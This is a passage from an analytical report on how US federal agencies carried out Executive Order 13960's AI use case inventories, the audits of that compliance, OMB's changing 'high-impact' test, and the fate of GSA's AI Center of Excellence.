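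The review is imperfect evidence because it dates the Community's founding to 2020 and credits the AI in Government Act, although the group opened in November 2019. But the Community would probably have listed the inventories among its achievements if it had worked on them. Individual members may have advised one another. The CIO Council, OMB and the agencies were responsible for the formal work, and the federal chief information officer published example scenarios for agencies unsure what to list.

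### Loose wording and the case for it

The order qualifies its requirements throughout. Agencies had to document, share and publish "to the extent practicable". They had to "strive" to carry out their plans for faulty systems, "subject to existing resource levels". Like Order 13859, the order depends on appropriations and creates no enforceable right. It also sets no penalty for an agency that leaves a faulty system running after the 180 days.

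There are decent reasons for some of this. The order had to cover NASA software that picks rock samples for planetary rovers and a health department chatbot that answers questions about building security, and no single accuracy standard would suit both. Publishing every detail of a fraud detection system would help people evade it. The clauses on money and court action are routine in executive orders. General wording also made the order easier to adapt. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* replaced the original instructions with new ones under Biden's order and a later law. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites Order 13960 as a basis for the lists. In late 2026, the Commerce Department still kept its list under a new name, the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, taken from an order that Trump signed that September.

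These arguments justify flexibility about the standard each system must meet, but they do much less to justify letting agencies keep that standard private. Trump could have let each agency choose its own error rate and testing schedule while requiring it to write them down and, where no secret was at stake, publish them. "Existing resource levels" is a reasonable limit on repairs, which cost money. It is a weaker reason to keep using a system that an agency has already judged unfit, although somebody would have to take over the system's work.

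The order's publication requirement had the most force because outsiders could see whether a list had appeared. *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, showed that only some agencies had complied with parts of the order during the summer of 2022. Outsiders had much less information about the reviews and the plans to fix or retire systems, since agencies judged their own systems and did not have to publish the plans.

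## What agencies carried out after 2020, and what became of the Center

In December 2022, two years after Trump signed Order 13960, Lawrence, Cui and Ho published an audit of that order, Order 13859 and the AI in Government Act. They split the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that the responsible office had met each one. They also searched more than 200 agencies for the plans on regulating AI required by Order 13859 and the inventories required by Order 13960.

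The audit could confirm that the government had met only about a quarter of the requirements. The exact share is unclear because the audit's totals disagree. Its text gives 11 of 45, or 24 percent, but its separate counts for the two orders and the act add up to 12, which matches its stated figure of 27 percent. The published summary, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), gives a less precise figure of "less than 40%".

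Only 12 percent of the agencies required to publish a plan under Order 13859 had done so. Under Order 13960, 168 of 220 agencies had no public inventory. Many of those agencies are small and may have had nothing to list, but of 23 large agencies already known to use AI, 11 had published no inventory. The published inventories had gaps, such as Customs and Border Protection's use of face recognition. The act required OMB to issue guidance on buying and using AI by September 2021, but GAO found in December 2023 that OMB still had not written it.

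Lawrence, Cui and Ho blamed a shortage of money and staff, and weak leadership both in the agencies and above them. This explanation is plausible because both orders assigned work without funding it, but the absence of a document does not establish the reason for it. Lawrence, Cui and Ho also acknowledged that they could not see unpublished work, so an agency that had sent OMB an inventory but never posted it would have looked the same as one that had never started.

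GAO had access to more information because it analyzed the inventories that agencies had submitted to OMB. Its December 2023 review covered 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal 2022. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use, according to MeriTalk. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports* noted that the findings echoed the Stanford audit. Poor publication of the inventories therefore cannot fully explain the Stanford audit's findings, at least at the large agencies.

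GAO found that only 228 of the listed uses were in production, while 516 were planned. For another 151, agencies gave a stage that the template did not offer, such as "exploratory". GAO could not determine the stage of another 346, more than a quarter of the total.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. It reported that by July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them. One of those agencies was the Office of Personnel Management, which had produced its overdue inventory of rotation programs.

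### From an order to a statute

In the same month as the Stanford audit, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act as part of the yearly defense bill. The act required the inventories by law, so a president could no longer end them simply by revoking Order 13960. It also put OMB's director in charge of the instructions.

Biden's order of October 2023 added to the system, and OMB followed it in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. This was the guidance that the AI in Government Act had required, about two and a half years late. Agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer, apply minimum safeguards to uses that affected people's rights or safety, and either publish a compliance plan or state that they did not use AI.

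Agencies did much better this time. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of large agencies had published a plan or statement by October 2024, compared with 12 percent under Order 13859. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 86 percent is 30 of 35 large agencies, while the earlier figure covered a different group that owed a different document. Still, all 24 of the biggest agencies published, 19 of them on time. Money remained short, and 65 percent of agencies had not asked Congress for AI-specific funding. Of the chief AI officers whose names were public, 89 percent already had another senior job.

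Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration kept much of its structure. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and a list of required safeguards.

Order 13960 remained in effect through these changes. GAO counted it among the orders with current requirements in July 2025. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, a page updated in April 2026, cited it as a basis for the agency's inventory. That page is the latest clear evidence that agencies treated the order as binding. It predates the September 2026 order that led Commerce to rename its list, but no revocation of Order 13960 has come to light. By then the order mattered less, because a statute also required the inventories and M-25-21 set more specific safeguards than the order's nine principles.

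The inventories became much more detailed. The 2021 requirements covered six items, while OMB's instructions for 2025 list 23 possible fields, including a system's data and vendor, and nine more for the riskiest systems already in operation. OMB told agencies to list a use when in doubt and said that embarrassment was not a valid reason to keep one off the public list.

### How fast the lists grew

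OMB's consolidated list contained 710 AI uses in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025. Reports differ on how much the list grew in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both reported growth of 105 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported nearly 70 percent, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported 69 percent.

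Both percentages are calculated correctly, but they start from different totals for 2024. The 105 percent rise starts from an earlier total of 1,757. The 69 percent rise starts from a revised total of about 2,130, which follows from Brookings' count of 351 risky uses, or 16.5 percent of the list. Both give roughly 3,600 uses. The additional 370 or so uses in the revised total were presumably late or corrected entries, so 69 percent is the better measure.

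Even that overstates how much more AI agencies were using. The table shows the four agencies with the longest lists in 2025. The agency figures for 2023 and 2024 are from GAO, and those for 2025 are from Government Executive.

| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 157 | 271 | 447 |
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| Energy | 178 | 79 | 340 |
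| All agencies on the list | 710 | 1,757, later about 2,130 | 3,611 |

NASA added 407 uses in a year, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. The agency had started to report research and development projects that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide increase would have been about 50 percent, or a little over 1,000 uses. The Energy Department's list has also grown and shrunk. The department attributed its 2023 increase to a clarification of what the research exemption covered, which had confused agencies under Order 13960.

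The series is also unreliable for earlier years. GAO's total of about 1,200 for fiscal 2022 is far above OMB's 710 for 2023, and agencies are unlikely to have abandoned 500 projects in between. Some of the later growth is surely real. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA".

Agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses on the list, according to Global Government Forum, and roughly 9 percent of the entries were for systems already retired. The count also misses much everyday use, because OMB let agencies report 20 common applications of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents and writing code. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees,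 but a chatbot used that widely might not appear as a separate entry.

### Which uses count as "high-impact"

The Biden-era rules graded AI systems by risk, which Order 13960 had not done. They required safeguards if AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome that affected rights or safety. M-25-21 still grades by risk but changed the test, so a use is now "high-impact" only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for such a decision or action. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

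The new test is narrower, and critics consider it too narrow. Software often ranks or flags cases for an official who makes the final decision. If a program ranks a tip about a possible threat near the bottom of a list, an agent may never reach it. The agent has then made no decision based on the program's output, but the ranking has determined what happens to the tip. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that whether AI is the principal basis "can be really hard to tell". Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

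In practice, the change has reclassified relatively few systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 85 percent (175) kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded the other 32 and raised eight that they had not flagged before. The total number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent because the list grew. Almost half of the 445 were at Veterans Affairs.

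The 32 downgrades are more worrying than one would expect from their number. Nine were law enforcement systems at the Justice Department, and the group included software for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also applied this test inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used it to remove systems from the high-impact category, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept systems in that category even when their output was not the sole basis for a decision.

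Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring high-impact systems up to standard or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time and that some removed the high-impact label. According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The public cannot tell from an empty field whether an agency skipped a test or only failed to report it.

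The Small Business Administration shows how much still depends on an agency's own judgment. According to MeriTalk's account of a May 2026 GAO report, it published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all at an early stage. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general found a pilot that was not on the list. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data analysis company Palantir in January to look for fraud in pandemic loans, and in July it said it was expanding the work.

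The inspector general believed that the pilot was high-impact. The agency's managers disagreed, even though the software could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. Their position is easier to defend if investigators examine every flagged loan from scratch, but a borrower could face an investigation because of the flag alone. The agency had not yet convened the board that was supposed to oversee its AI. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a yearly inventory of all its AI uses and a better process for identifying the high-impact ones.

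### The Center after 2020

The Center had no formal part in this system of lists and labels. Its best-known product from these years is the *AI Guide for Government*, an online handbook for senior officials. It resembles the guide to investing in AI that Babitch had planned in 2020. The handbook advises agencies on how to organize for AI, train staff, prepare data and choose a first project, but they were not required to follow it.

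It is hard to tell how well the Center performed its seven duties under the AI in Government Act. Stanford's method of searching public sources can confirm duties that leave a public trace, such as holding meetings or running a website. The other five duties consist of advice and consultation, and a conversation with OMB's director about policy seldom leaves a public record, so a lack of evidence for these duties does not show that the Center failed to perform them.

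Others largely took over the duty to publish information on agencies' AI projects. The website AI.gov gathered agencies' inventories and compliance plans for a time, and OMB has published the combined data on the code-sharing site GitHub since the 2024 round. GSA itself was also slow to appear in the inventories. GAO counted no AI uses at GSA for 2023 and 24 for 2024.

GSA then reorganized its technology work under the second Trump administration. It closed 18F, a TTS team that had designed and built software for other agencies and that Brookings now calls "defunct". TTS survived, and on December 31, 2025, GSA filed its review of the year's AI work, *AI in Action* (2025), under TTS's name. It is unclear how the cuts affected the Center's staff.

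GSA's way of helping other agencies had changed by then. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, Whitman (2025) described GSA's contribution mainly as shared products: the USAi platform, discounted government-wide deals with AI companies (called OneGov), and faster security approval for cloud services. Agencies can use these without having GSA specialists work beside their staff, which is how GSA had helped the JAIC. The Community of Practice was the only part of Cheriyan's 2019 plan that had clearly survived, and it was still on GSA's website in October 2026. At that time, GSA's *SI governance* page, which uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout, listed an officer, a board and a committee responsible for GSA's own AI. The page did not mention the Center, though its menu still had a link to the wider Centers of Excellence program.

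The Center may no longer have a legal basis of its own. Its section of the AI in Government Act was due to expire on December 27, 2025. In July 2025, GAO still listed running the Center among GSA's current duties. No extension has come to light since, nor has any announcement that the Center closed. The section needed no further vote to expire, so it most likely lapsed on schedule. Congress could still revive it, as it did with the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances agencies' technology projects, after that fund's authorization had lapsed for two months.

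A lapse would end GSA's duty to staff an AI center, and GSA could then close it without asking Congress. GSA could also continue the same work, which it had begun before the act and can sell under the separate Centers of Excellence law for as long as that law lasts. The act's duties for OMB and other agencies continue with or without a lapse.
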